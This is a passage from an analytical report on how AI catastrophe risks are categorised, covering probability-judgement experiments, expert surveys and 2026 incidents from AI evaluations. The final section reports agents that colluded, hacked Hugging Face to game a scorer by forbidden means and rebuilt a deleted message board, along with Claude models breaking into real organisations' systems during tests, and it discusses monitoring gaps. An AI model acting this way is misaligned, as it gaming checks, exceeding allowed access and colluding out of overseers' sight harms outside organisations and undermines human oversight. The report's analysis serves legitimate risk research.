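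| Bengio and colleagues | No heading in the contents | A malfunction | A malfunction, as unreliability |
| Shah and colleagues | An area of its own | The active kind comes under misalignment | An area for the system's own mistakes |
| Hendrycks and co-authors | Rogue AIs | Mainly rogue AIs | Mainly organisational risks |

The Code places loss of control after misalignment, while Shah and colleagues place it partly inside misalignment. An estimate of "the risk from misalignment" might therefore include most of the risk from loss of control or be only one input to it. Someone who combined figures from the two schemes could count the same catastrophes twice, even if each scheme were orderly on its own.

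### The case for leaving the lists mixed

A hospital sends a patient with diabetes and a broken leg to two departments. This overlap doesn't mean the departments are badly designed, and it would be foolish to merge them or to forbid patients from visiting more than one. But the hospital's managers can't get the number of patients by adding up the departments' lists, because some patients are on more than one.

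Shah and colleagues' defence of their list has the same structure, and it seems to be the strongest defence of mixed lists in general. A list that assigns work has to assign every danger to someone who can act on it. The misaligned system with a criminal accomplice, for example, concerns both the people who vet users and the people who monitor the system. Shah and colleagues expect that applying the measures from each area involved will be productive in such cases.

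The same defence works for lists that divide responsibility. Managers can act on organisational risks, and governments can act on races between companies, without first agreeing which would be the real cause of a given disaster. A rule that each disaster belongs under only one heading might let each of them avoid responsibility by placing the disaster under somebody else's.

The defence has limits even when nobody is adding anything up. Remedies overlap too, since monitoring is listed as a measure against both misuse and misalignment, so a list organised by remedy isn't necessarily tidier than any other. Some combinations of risks may also need measures that neither area would suggest alone, which Shah and colleagues leave to future work. A practical list can also have gaps as easily as any other list, and these are much harder to handle than overlaps because no category covers the missing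 risk.

In these documents, careful writers put causes, conditions and harms in the same lists, and often say so. None of the documents shows that anyone has miscounted. The repository contains no probabilities to add, and Shah and colleagues compare their areas without totalling them. But Slattery and colleagues write that the field would benefit from assessing how likely and how severe the risks are. If experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe under each of the 24 subdomains, they could count the grid disaster in three of their estimates.

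## Experiments on how categories change probability judgements

Experts' probability estimates for the repository's individual subdomains could themselves be wrong. Psychologists have found that people's estimates for an event depend on how it is described and which other possibilities are listed with it. If the same is true of AI risks, subtracting the overlaps between subdomains would remove the double counting but leave the errors in the individual estimates.

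### A car that will not start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave college students a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start. It had six named branches and a seventh for all other problems. The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch, and their answers had to add up to 100. Two smaller groups saw diagrams from which the researchers had removed three of the six named branches. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, reproduce the average answers, rounded here to whole percentages:

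| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | First pruned tree (29) | Second pruned tree (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | – |
| Starting system | 20% | – | 36% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | – |
| Ignition system | 14% | – | 34% |
| Engine | 8% | 12% | – |
| Mischief | 5% | – | 7% |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 23% |

If the students with pruned trees had fully allowed for the missing branches, they would have put 47% under "all other problems" in one group and 61% in the other. They moved only about 16% and 28% of the missing branches' share there. The rest went to the branches they could see, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%, although the students had been given no reason to think battery failure was more likely.

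The researchers repeated the task with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience. Those who saw the first pruned tree put 22% under "all other problems", but the answers of mechanics who saw the full tree implied that it should have been 44%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", compared with the students' 16%. But there were only 13 mechanics in one group and 16 in the other, so the difference may be due to chance.

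Slovic and colleagues report a second study that replicated the result and asked how likely starting failures were overall. People with pruned trees gave lower answers, so an incomplete list can lower the estimated total as well as distort how people divide it. Fischhoff and colleagues found that presenting one branch as two made it seem more important.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, set out to test three of the possible reasons for the shortfall in "all other problems". People may fail to think of the missing causes (availability), be unsure which branch a cause belongs to (ambiguity), or trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). Ambiguity could be especially troublesome with AI risks. People are unlikely to put a flat battery under mischief, but they could reasonably put the grid disaster under any of the three labels.

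The three-part list resembles a pruned tree because it leaves out misuse. In the earlier invented example, 20 of 100 catastrophes began with misuse. Forecasters who saw only error, goal divergence and "anything else", and who behaved like the people in these experiments, would move 3 to 8 of those 20 percentage points to "anything else" and spread the rest over the two named causes. A developer who relied on their estimates would spend too much on the named causes and too little on keeping out malicious users.

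### Naming the parts

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offer a general explanation of why descriptions matter. On their account, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of *support*, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. If *s*(*A*) is the support for one description and *s*(*B*) the support for its alternative, the judged probability of *A* is

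*s*(*A*) / [*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)].

The main assumption is that "unpacking" a description, by naming some of its parts, usually increases its support. People judge death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" to be more probable than death from "natural causes", although the two phrases cover the same deaths. The longer phrase may remind them of causes they had forgotten or make familiar causes more vivid.

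In an example with invented numbers, "an error" has a support of 2 and everything else has 8, so a forecaster puts the chance that an AI catastrophe began with an error at 20%. If rewriting the category as "a mistake in training, a mistake in maintenance, or any other error" raises its support to 3, the forecaster's estimate rises to 3/11, or 27%, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI.

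The formula also explains why separate estimates can add up to more than 100% even when the categories don't overlap. Suppose a catastrophe has three possible first causes, each with a support of 2 when named. A forecaster asked about one cause compares it with "anything else", which ought to have a support of 4 but may have only 3, because the other two causes aren't named. The forecaster therefore answers 2/5, or 40%, and the answers for all three causes total 120%. Brenner and Koehler (1999) study this loss of support when people lump several alternatives together in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*. When there are only two possibilities, each is the only alternative to the other, and Tversky and Koehler found that the two judgements add up to 100%.

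Tversky and Koehler ran an experiment in which chance picked the category, because people might otherwise reasonably treat the wording as a hint, since a researcher who mentions cancer presumably has a reason. They asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples had that many children. Although the digit could not be a hint, the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

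Tversky and Koehler found that the excess was smaller when people estimated frequencies instead of probabilities, and larger when the evidence fit several of the possibilities. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky examine the second finding in more detail in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*. This finding could matter for AI because a news report about an agent that breaks out of a test environment fits goal divergence, loss of control and error equally well. A forecaster who reads the report might raise all three estimates, even if the categories were exclusive and nothing in the report favoured one over another.

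Steven Sloman and others reported in 2004 that unpacking a category into unusual examples can lower its estimated probability rather than raise it, presumably because people judge the whole category by the examples they see. Listing a misprinted manual first among AI errors might make error seem less dangerous than the word "error" alone would.

### Starting from equal shares

People who know nothing about *K* exclusive possibilities can justify giving each a probability of 1/*K*. Fox and Rottenstreich reported in 2003 that people's estimates lean towards these equal shares even when they know more, so their estimates depend on how many categories the possibilities are divided into. Psychologists call this partition dependence. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* describes two studies in which people could express doubt by giving a lower and an upper probability instead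 of a single figure, and their ranges still depended on the categories.

Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model such a judgement as a mixture of the support for an event and an equal share. In a simplified version, *e* is the probability that a person would give on the evidence alone and *w* is the weight that the evidence gets:

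judged probability = *we* + (1 − *w*)/*K*.

If the evidence alone would put misuse at 10% and *w* is 0.7, a forecaster given three categories says 17%, and one given six says 12%. On this model, the number of categories matters less as *w* rises, so it should affect people with a lot of relevant knowledge less. Few people have much evidence about how AI catastrophes begin, which is a reason to expect *w* to be low.

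The repository shows how much the choice of categories could matter. If one of its seven domains contained six of the 24 subdomains, people would assign that domain 14% of the risk by dividing it equally among domains, and 25% by dividing it equally among subdomains.

Dividing probability equally among the branches doesn't fully explain the students' estimates for the car that would not start. A student who considered only the number of branches would have assigned "all other problems" one seventh of the failures on the full tree and a quarter on a pruned one, a rise of 11 percentage points. With the first pruned tree, the actual rise was six points. People apparently give an unnamed remainder less than its share, even when they otherwise tend to divide probability evenly.

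Clemen and Ulu build on this model to develop a method for reducing the bias. If a forecaster always judges whether something will or won't be the first cause, *K* is always 2, so the equal share is constant and subtraction removes it. Suppose the evidence supports probabilities of 20% for error and 10% for misuse, and *w* is still 0.7. The forecaster would give 22% for misuse, 29% for error and 36% for "error or misuse". Subtracting the figure for error from the figure for "error or misuse" leaves 7% for misuse. Differences calculated this way for every category add up to 70%, and scaling them up to total 100% puts misuse back at 10%. But the subtraction works only for exclusive categories, so nobody could use it directly on the three-part list.

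Counting categories also affects how people use new information. Fox and Levav, in *Partition–Edit–Count*, argue that people often divide the possibilities into equal cases, cross out those that the information rules out, and count what remains. Their participants' answers changed with irrelevant information, small differences in wording and the way the events were grouped. An investigator might think a disaster was 60% likely to have begun with goal divergence, 30% with misuse and 10% with error, and then learn that nobody had meant any harm. This rules out misuse, so the probabilities should become 86% for goal divergence and 14% for error. Someone who crosses out misuse and counts the two remaining causes will say 50% each.

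### Scenarios with more detail

The probability that two things both happen can't be higher than the probability of either one. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found many ways to get people to break this rule. In their best-known experiment, 142 undergraduates read a description of Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. Asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, 85% chose the second. When the description said only that she was a 31-year-old woman, almost everybody obeyed the rule.

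A more relevant experiment used 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and averaged 0.14%. The other group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations, and averaged 0.47%. These averages are geometric means, which stop a few very high answers from dominating. The two events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, but the invasion gave forecasters a reason for the break. No forecaster saw both versions, so none could notice the inconsistency.

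Tversky and Kahneman suggest that when a scenario names a cause, people find it more natural to judge how likely the effect would be *if* the cause occurred, and that this judgement then raises their estimate of the chance that both occur. If so, stories about AI catastrophe are a risky basis for estimates. In the grid disaster, the scoring slip, wrong goal, hidden copies and failed shutdown each help to explain what happens next. A reader may well find the whole story more believable than the statement that an AI system will cause a deadly blackout, though every added detail makes the story less probable.

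Some psychologists object that "probable" can mean something like "plausible" in ordinary speech, so that the people who answered the Linda question made no mistake. Tversky and Kahneman anticipated this with a bet that didn't mention probability. Players chose a sequence of colours and would win $25 if it turned up somewhere in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red. One choice was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with a green in front, so the shorter sequence would win whenever the longer one did. Of the 125 people who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence. The objection may still explain some of the answers about Linda. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that they designed their problems to produce errors, so their percentages do not show how common such errors are elsewhere.

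They also found ways to reduce the error. In one problem, students estimated the percentage of men in a health survey who had had a heart attack, and the percentage who were over 55 and had had one.

| How they asked | Students who gave the combination a higher figure |
|---|---|
| Percentages | 65% |
| Percentages, with a separate question first about men over 55 | 31% |
| Numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
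| Numbers out of 100 men, with the separate question first | 11% |

This matters for the earlier advice to ask forecasters how likely each pair of labels is. In the example of 1,000 futures, 5.0% involved a catastrophe with both goal divergence and loss of control. A forecaster who finds that combination convincing might say 6.5%, which is impossible if only 5.3% involved goal divergence. If the other figures stayed the same, subtracting the overlaps would give a total of 8.0% instead of 9.5%. It would be better to ask how many of 1,000 futures fit each label, and only then how many fit both.

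### What carries over to labels that overlap

The experiments on fault trees and equal shares used categories meant to be exclusive, and the conjunction experiments compared an event with a narrower event inside it. The three AI labels overlap, but none contains another, so applying the results to them is an inference. However, most of the suggested mechanisms don't seem to need exclusive categories. A person can forget an unnamed cause, or find a detailed story convincing, whether or not the categories overlap.

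Estimates for overlapping labels can add up to more than the estimate for the total without contradiction, as the example of a thousand futures showed, whereas estimates for exclusive categories cannot. So if experts' estimates for the three labels add up to more than their own total, the excess might come from overlap, from unpacking or from both.

The biases could also work in opposite directions. Naming three dangers may raise the estimate for each of them, while leaving out misuse may lower the overall estimate. People may struggle with even the simplest question about the total, which is how likely a catastrophe with *at least one* of the labels is. Tests of whether people judge "A or B" at least as likely as A alone have had mixed results, with some finding many violations and others few.

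### A direct test

An experiment could separate these effects by randomly assigning forecasters to one of three lists. The first group would estimate the chance of a catastrophe that *involves* goal divergence, loss of control, catastrophic error or none of these. The second would estimate the chance of a catastrophe that *begins with* goal divergence, error, misuse or something else, so each catastrophe would fit only one category. The third would get the second group's list with "involves" instead of "begins with". Without the third group, researchers could not tell whether a difference between the first two came from the overlap between categories or from the mention of misuse.

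Everyone would also estimate the total chance of catastrophe, half of them before seeing their list and half afterwards. The early answers would provide a baseline, and a shift in the later ones would show that the list had changed people's estimates. In the second group, a sum greater than the total would be inconsistent. The other two groups would also estimate, at the very end, how many of 1,000 futures carry each combination of labels, so that the researchers could work out how much of any excess comes from overlap between labels.

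Testing whether people double count would take a separate experiment. The researchers could show other people the first group's average figures for the three labels and ask for the total chance of catastrophe. Anyone who added the figures without asking how far the labels overlap would be making the mistake described in the argument against the list.

The experiment would need many participants because opinions about AI catastrophe differ widely. If answers typically differ from the middle one by a factor of ten (a standard deviation of 1 on a base-10 logarithmic scale), it would need about 500 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a list that raised estimates by half. There may not be enough specialists, so most participants would probably have to be general forecasters or members of the public.

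Since nobody knows the true chance of an AI catastrophe, the experiment could show that answers depend on the list of categories, but not which list gives more accurate answers. A second version could use 100 short reports of invented accidents, with the causes and overlaps fixed in advance. Participants would read the reports, then estimate from memory how many fitted each category. The researchers could compare these estimates with the true numbers.

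## What expert surveys and forecasts of AI catastrophe show

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, has already run something close to one part of this experiment. It asks randomly chosen groups of researchers slightly different questions about human extinction, one of which mentions loss of control. In 2022 and 2023, researchers who got that question gave higher probabilities than those who got a more general one, even though the general question covers more ways the disaster could happen.

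### Two questions about extinction

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked two questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ only in the cause, which is "future AI advances" in the general question and "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" in the control question. Neither has a time limit. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey that repeated both questions and added a version of the general question covering only the next 100 years.

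| Question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| General | Median 5%, mean 15.7% (149 people) | Median 5%, mean 16.2% (1,321 people) |
| Control | Median 10%, mean 20.5% (162 people) | Median 10%, mean 19.4% (661 people) |
| General, within 100 years | Not asked | Median 5%, mean 14.4% (655 people) |

Every catastrophe that counts under the control question should also count under the general one, because AI would have to advance before people could fail to control future advanced AI. The reverse doesn't hold, because AI could also cause a catastrophe without any loss of control, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes. A single respondent who answered 5% to the general question and 10% to the control question would therefore be contradicting themselves.

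No respondent saw more than one of these questions, however, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. AI Impacts notes that different people's answers don't logically have to be consistent with each other, but these groups were drawn at random from the same population. If every researcher would give the control question an answer no higher than the general one, the population's median and mean could not be higher for the control question. Small groups might still give higher figures for control by chance, but this should happen less as the groups grow.

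### Chance and round numbers

The 2022 result could reasonably be due to chance. The means differ by 4.8 percentage points, and given the published spread of the answers, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in twelve even if the true means were equal. The 2023 gap was smaller, at 3.2 points, but the groups were several times larger, so chance would produce a gap at least that large less than one time in a hundred.

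Rounding can explain why the medians look so far apart. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, called the higher figure for control odd in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* and suggested that the true median might be close to the divide between 5% and 10%. People tend to answer 5% or 10%, and seldom 7%, so a slight change of opinion can double the median. In 2023, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents answered at least 10%, depending on the question. The 51.4% must be for the control question, because no other question had a median of 10%. If 2% of the people who answered that question had said 5% instead of 10% or more, its median would have fallen below 10%.

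Rounding doesn't explain the gap between the means, though, or why the middle half of the answers spanned 29 percentage points for the control question and only 19 for the general one in both years. The control question seems to have raised the higher answers as well as the median.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods defends its main finding by comparing the survey questions. If the median researcher gives a 5% chance of extinction or disempowerment within 100 years, the chance for all time is presumably at least 5%. The same reasoning applied to the control question gives at least 10%, yet the general question produced a median of 5%. The finding that the median is *at least* 5% still holds, but one of the answers needs explaining.

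### A cause that people can picture

AI Impacts offers another explanation, the representativeness heuristic, by which people judge an event likely because it resembles their idea of how such things happen. Tversky and Kahneman explained several of the conjunction errors they found in the same way. "AI advances" is a very vague cause, whereas machines that nobody can control are familiar from research papers and films.

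Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the survey and later regretted it, objected that its questions dwell on extinction without specifying a mechanism. The question about losing control of AI does roughly specify one, and it produced higher estimates. Adding a mechanism might therefore make the question clearer without lowering the estimates.

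Other parts of the survey show how much wording can matter. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. An occupation is presumably made up of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify. The paper also cites a study by Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on whether the question included example odds of unlikely events.

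Some respondents may also have misread the control question as "If people cannot control advanced AI, how likely is it that extinction follows?" That is the probability of extinction given loss of control, which can be far higher than the probability that both happen. If one respondent in ten read the question this way and answered 32 points higher as a result, the mean would rise by 3.2 points, which is the whole gap in 2023. These respondents' beliefs about AI could still be coherent.

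The conjunction effect and the conditional reading predict the same result, so the published figures cannot distinguish between them. Giving some researchers both questions would help, as would asking others first how likely people are to lose control of AI and then how likely extinction would be if they did.

A second puzzle in the 2023 results does involve the same people. Nearly everyone in the survey also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, well below the 16.2% for the general question, although extinction is only one example of an extremely bad outcome. Offering five options may have lowered the figure, because people who lean towards equal shares would lean towards 20% there and towards 50% on a single yes-or-no question.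 But in 2022, with the same wording, the means were 14% for "extremely bad" and 15.7% for the general question, so a lean towards equal shares can't fully explain the 2023 gap.

### The fourth survey

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It invited 19,874 authors from six leading AI venues, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, the median answer to the general question was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. The median had doubled from 5% in a year, while the mean had risen by about two points. This would be expected if opinion had been close to the divide between 5% and 10%, where a small shift could move the median from one round number to the other.

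The median answer to the general question has now reached 10%, the same as the median for Grace and colleagues' control question in 2023. The reversal may still exist, though, because Portfolio gives no separate figure for the control question. It reports only a mean of 18.2% for all three versions together, from 1,489 answers. That is almost the same as the mean for the general question alone, so the other two versions together must also have averaged about 18%. Both could have been near 18%, or the control question could have been higher and the 100-year question lower, as in 2023.

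The survey also asked about misuse and wrong goals separately, but respondents rated how much concern various developments over the next 30 years deserve, not how likely they are. About seven in ten said that dangerous groups obtaining powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI whose goals were set badly. These percentages do not show that misuse is more likely. As Grace and colleagues noted of the same ratings in 2023, a respondent may be concerned about something because it is likely or because it would be especially disastrous.

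*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, comes closer to estimating risks one at a time. In a Delphi study, experts normally answer in several rounds and see a summary of the others' views in between. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, apparently describing the same study, reports a 10% chance that AI causes catastrophic harm within five years if nobody introduces further safeguards. The median from AI Impacts is also 10%, but for a quite different event. Here "catastrophic" means more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a $100 billion loss alone would fall far short of a catastrophe in the sense used in this report.

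NDTV lists AI systems that gain dangerous capabilities and people who use AI to develop weapons as two of the leading risks. A system that helps a terrorist design a virus would fall under both, but this overlap is not a problem here because the study was meant to rank the risks.

### Starting from the catastrophe

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, avoided the problem of the total by assuming that the catastrophe had already happened. They asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, of whom 75 replied, to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option:

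- A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
- Many AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically once they are powerful enough, and people lose all influence over the future.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence.
- People fight a war that developments in AI have made worse.
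- Somebody deliberately misuses AI.

The definitions remove some of the overlap by giving certain scenarios priority. The third scenario excludes any catastrophe that also fits the first or second, and the misuse scenario excludes wars. This resembles the earlier convention of counting a catastrophe under error whenever an error came first. But no such rule separates the war scenario from the first two, so a war during which an AI system with its own goals takes over could be counted under the war scenario or one of the first two. One of the survey's authors acknowledged in the comments that the scenarios were not fully exclusive and advised readers to treat the results as a rough guide.

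Neither loss of control nor error has its own entry here. Loss of control is part of each of the first three scenarios, which also involve goal divergence, and the word "accidentally" in the second scenario describes an error.

The five scenarios had medians between 10% and 12.5%, and "other" had a median of 20%. Researchers disagreed much more than these medians suggest, since every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. The high figure for "other" is surprising because, in the experiments with cars that would not start, people underestimated the probability of causes that the diagram left out. These researchers may have avoided this error because they had specific missing scenarios in mind. In the survey, some described their own scenarios, most of which had never been published.

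The results also show why medians are a poor guide to double counting. The medians for the first three scenarios add up to between 30% and 37.5%. But when Clarke and colleagues added each person's answers for those scenarios and then took the median of the totals, they got 50%. Suppose three researchers each put 90% on a different scenario and 5% on each of the other two. Every scenario has a median of 5%, so the medians total 15%, while each researcher's answers total 100%. Adding medians can therefore give a figure that is too low even where the categories overlap, so a reasonable-looking sum is very weak evidence against double counting.

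The two surveys count different events as AI catastrophes, so the share attributed to misuse in Clarke and colleagues' survey should not simply be applied to the 10% from AI Impacts. Clarke and colleagues defined an AI catastrophe as any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A commenter noticed that this includes a nuclear war that a well-behaved AI would have prevented, had anyone built it. An author confirmed that they had meant to include such cases but was unsure whether respondents had understood this. Such a war would not count under the general question from AI Impacts, because AI advances would not have caused it.

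### Risk factors and separate totals

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, over the next hundred years, both in total and by cause. He gives 1 in 10 for AI whose goals conflict with ours, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made risks, 1 in 50 for other human-made risks, and much less for everything else on his list. These figures add up to about 19%, but his total is 1 in 6, or about 17%. The difference is small and the numbers are deliberately rough, so readers can infer little from it about how he reached the total.

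Ord does, however, point out that a total depends on how far the risks overlap. He also separates the risks on his list from what he calls *risk factors*, which make several of those risks worse. His main example is war between great powers. Such a war might never destroy humanity's potential by itself, but it could lead countries to build dangerous weapons or to rush their work on AI. Ord measures the contribution of a factor by comparing two situations:

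*P*(catastrophe | the factor as it stands) − *P*(catastrophe | the factor at its lowest).

He guesses that about a tenth of all existential risk would disappear if people could be sure that the great powers would not fight. That is a tenth of 17%, or 1.7 percentage points, which should not be added to the 17% because it is already counted there under AI, pandemics and other causes. It would make sense to treat loss of control the same way, without listing it as a separate cause.

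The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 that asked about human extinction from AI, nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and other causes. A nuclear war started by an AI system could count under both AI and nuclear weapons. If forecasters counted it under both, their answers for each cause could correctly add up to more than their total for all causes. But the organisers asked for the total separately, so it doesn't depend on how forecasters classified such a war, unless they calculated it by adding up their other answers.

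The totals from AI Impacts, Ord and the tournament do not appear to come from adding overlapping categories. The error in step 4 of the original argument remains possible, but no published total for AI catastrophe is known to contain it.

*Existential risk from AI survey results* reports how 44 people who work on long-term AI risk answered two questions from Rob Bensinger in 2021. One question was about existential risk from too little technical research on AI safety, and the other was about risk from AI systems that don't do what the people deploying them intended. A disaster caused by a wrong goal that better research would have corrected belongs under both. Neither category contains the other, so a respondent could coherently give either one the higher figure, and adding the two figures would not give the probability of any particular event. A commenter who kept a database of published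 estimates compared Bensinger's results with several others, including Ord's, but warned that most such figures aren't directly comparable because people define the event in different ways.

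## How accident records handle events with several causes

Accident investigators have a real event to examine, unlike forecasters who disagree about an AI catastrophe. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI systems under test had broken into other organisations' computers, and the companies, outside researchers and reporters all had to explain what had gone wrong. These incidents were not catastrophes, but they show whether people treat goal divergence, loss of control and error as rival explanations once they have the details.

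### The breach of Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents practice problems to test how well its models could attack software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research group.

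OpenAI had accidentally given many of these agents unsolvable problems. The agents looked for a way to make the scoring software give them a passing score anyway, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that software worked. Their instructions allowed only one method of solving each problem, so they were seeking a pass by means OpenAI had ruled out. This is goal divergence much like that in the grid case, where the system kept *reported* outages low. Wijk and colleagues found that agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

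OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also attributes the incident to misalignment, but describes human failures too. One team had seen agents exchanging messages in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in July did not know how significant those messages were. OpenAI had not run its monitoring software on these tests. It estimates that the version it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

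The agents also made a mistake. Most had already got the right answers by cheating, but they believed the scorer would check how they got them. OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during these tests. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the public ChatGPT product's instructions and surrounding software. Both the agents' tendencies and the missing precautions therefore seem to have been necessary, or nearly so, and an epidemiologist could attribute the whole incident to each.

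Loss of control is harder to judge. In early July, security staff rebuilt an internal service and unknowingly wiped the agents' message board, which the agents set up again by 8 July. OpenAI began stopping the tests only on 19 July, after an alert. Nobody was directing the agents during those eleven days, although OpenAI could presumably have stopped them sooner if it had known. This arguably meets the EU Code's definition of loss of control, but probably not the stricter one in the International AI Safety Report. OpenAI wrote that current models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents", but did not describe this event as one.

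OpenAI (2026) first gave the breach a much narrower label, announcing a "security incident during model evaluation" on 21 July. A week later, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI was just completing a task and didn't know it was hacking, which is hard to reconcile with what Wijk and colleagues later found. When the full reports came out in August, a Fortune article (2026) called the breach a "rogue AI incident", while Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on the people who had missed the signs.

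### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

On 30 July, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations, three in total. Each model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Each model was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests.

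Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model in a test). It had seen no model pursue a goal of its own, and it thought the models had believed, arguably with good reason, that the real systems were part of the exercise. On this account, people mistakenly left a connection open, and the models drew a false conclusion about where they were.

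In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident and withdrew that judgement, which had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, which had published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. Researchers re-ran the model from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model was more likely to mention possible harm but otherwise behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same computer output without the preceding history, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and pursued their task recklessly.

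This reversal shows how hard it can be to apply definitions that don't overlap. Shah and colleagues' test depends on whether a system knowingly caused the harm. By that test, Anthropic's July report describes mistakes and its September report leans towards misalignment, at least for Mythos 5, even though the model had done nothing new between the two reports. To apply the definitions, someone must find out what the model knew, and Anthropic describes its evidence about the model's internal state as weak.

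"Misalignment" in the September report also isn't quite the same as goal divergence. Anthropic still found no goals beyond the assigned task. The models were trying to do what the testers had asked, but they gave too little weight to harm to others. This was goal divergence if the intended goal included leaving strangers' computers alone, as it surely did, or a failure to respect limits if the goal was only the exercise. An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, is even harder to classify. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, and it became much less likely to attack when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

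In its September report, Anthropic added a cause to its account and kept human error as another. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended.

People had also failed to notice what the models were doing. Neither of the first two organisations that Anthropic reached had detected the break-ins. But the models did not try to hide the evidence, and Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first signs. In the fourth incident, in January, the model broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task, so the problem was partly that the system could not stop itself.

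Reporters again labeled the incidents differently. In July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the models "broke out" of their testing environment, although Anthropic had said they used an open path. In September, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, traced the incidents to a mistake but also mentioned "AI breakout events". The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blamed how companies obtain tests from outside suppliers.

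### The labels side by side

The evidence for each label looks like this:

| | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Goal divergence | They sought a passing score by forbidden means | They pursued the assigned task with too little regard for harm |
| Loss of control | They acted without direction for days and rebuilt their message board | Nobody noticed the break-ins, but the models did not hide them |
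| Human error | Impossible problems, missing monitoring, neglected warnings | An internet connection that nobody intended |
| System error | They were wrong about how the scorer worked | Some took real systems for simulated ones |

The people describing the events chose these labels:

| | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Developer at first | Security incident | Closer to operational failure than misalignment |
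| Developer later | Misalignment, missing safeguards and a weak response to warnings | Misalignment, in tests that should have been isolated |
| Outside investigators | Misalignment incident | No findings published so far |
| Press | Rogue AI, or missed warnings | Break-out, mistake, or supplier problem |

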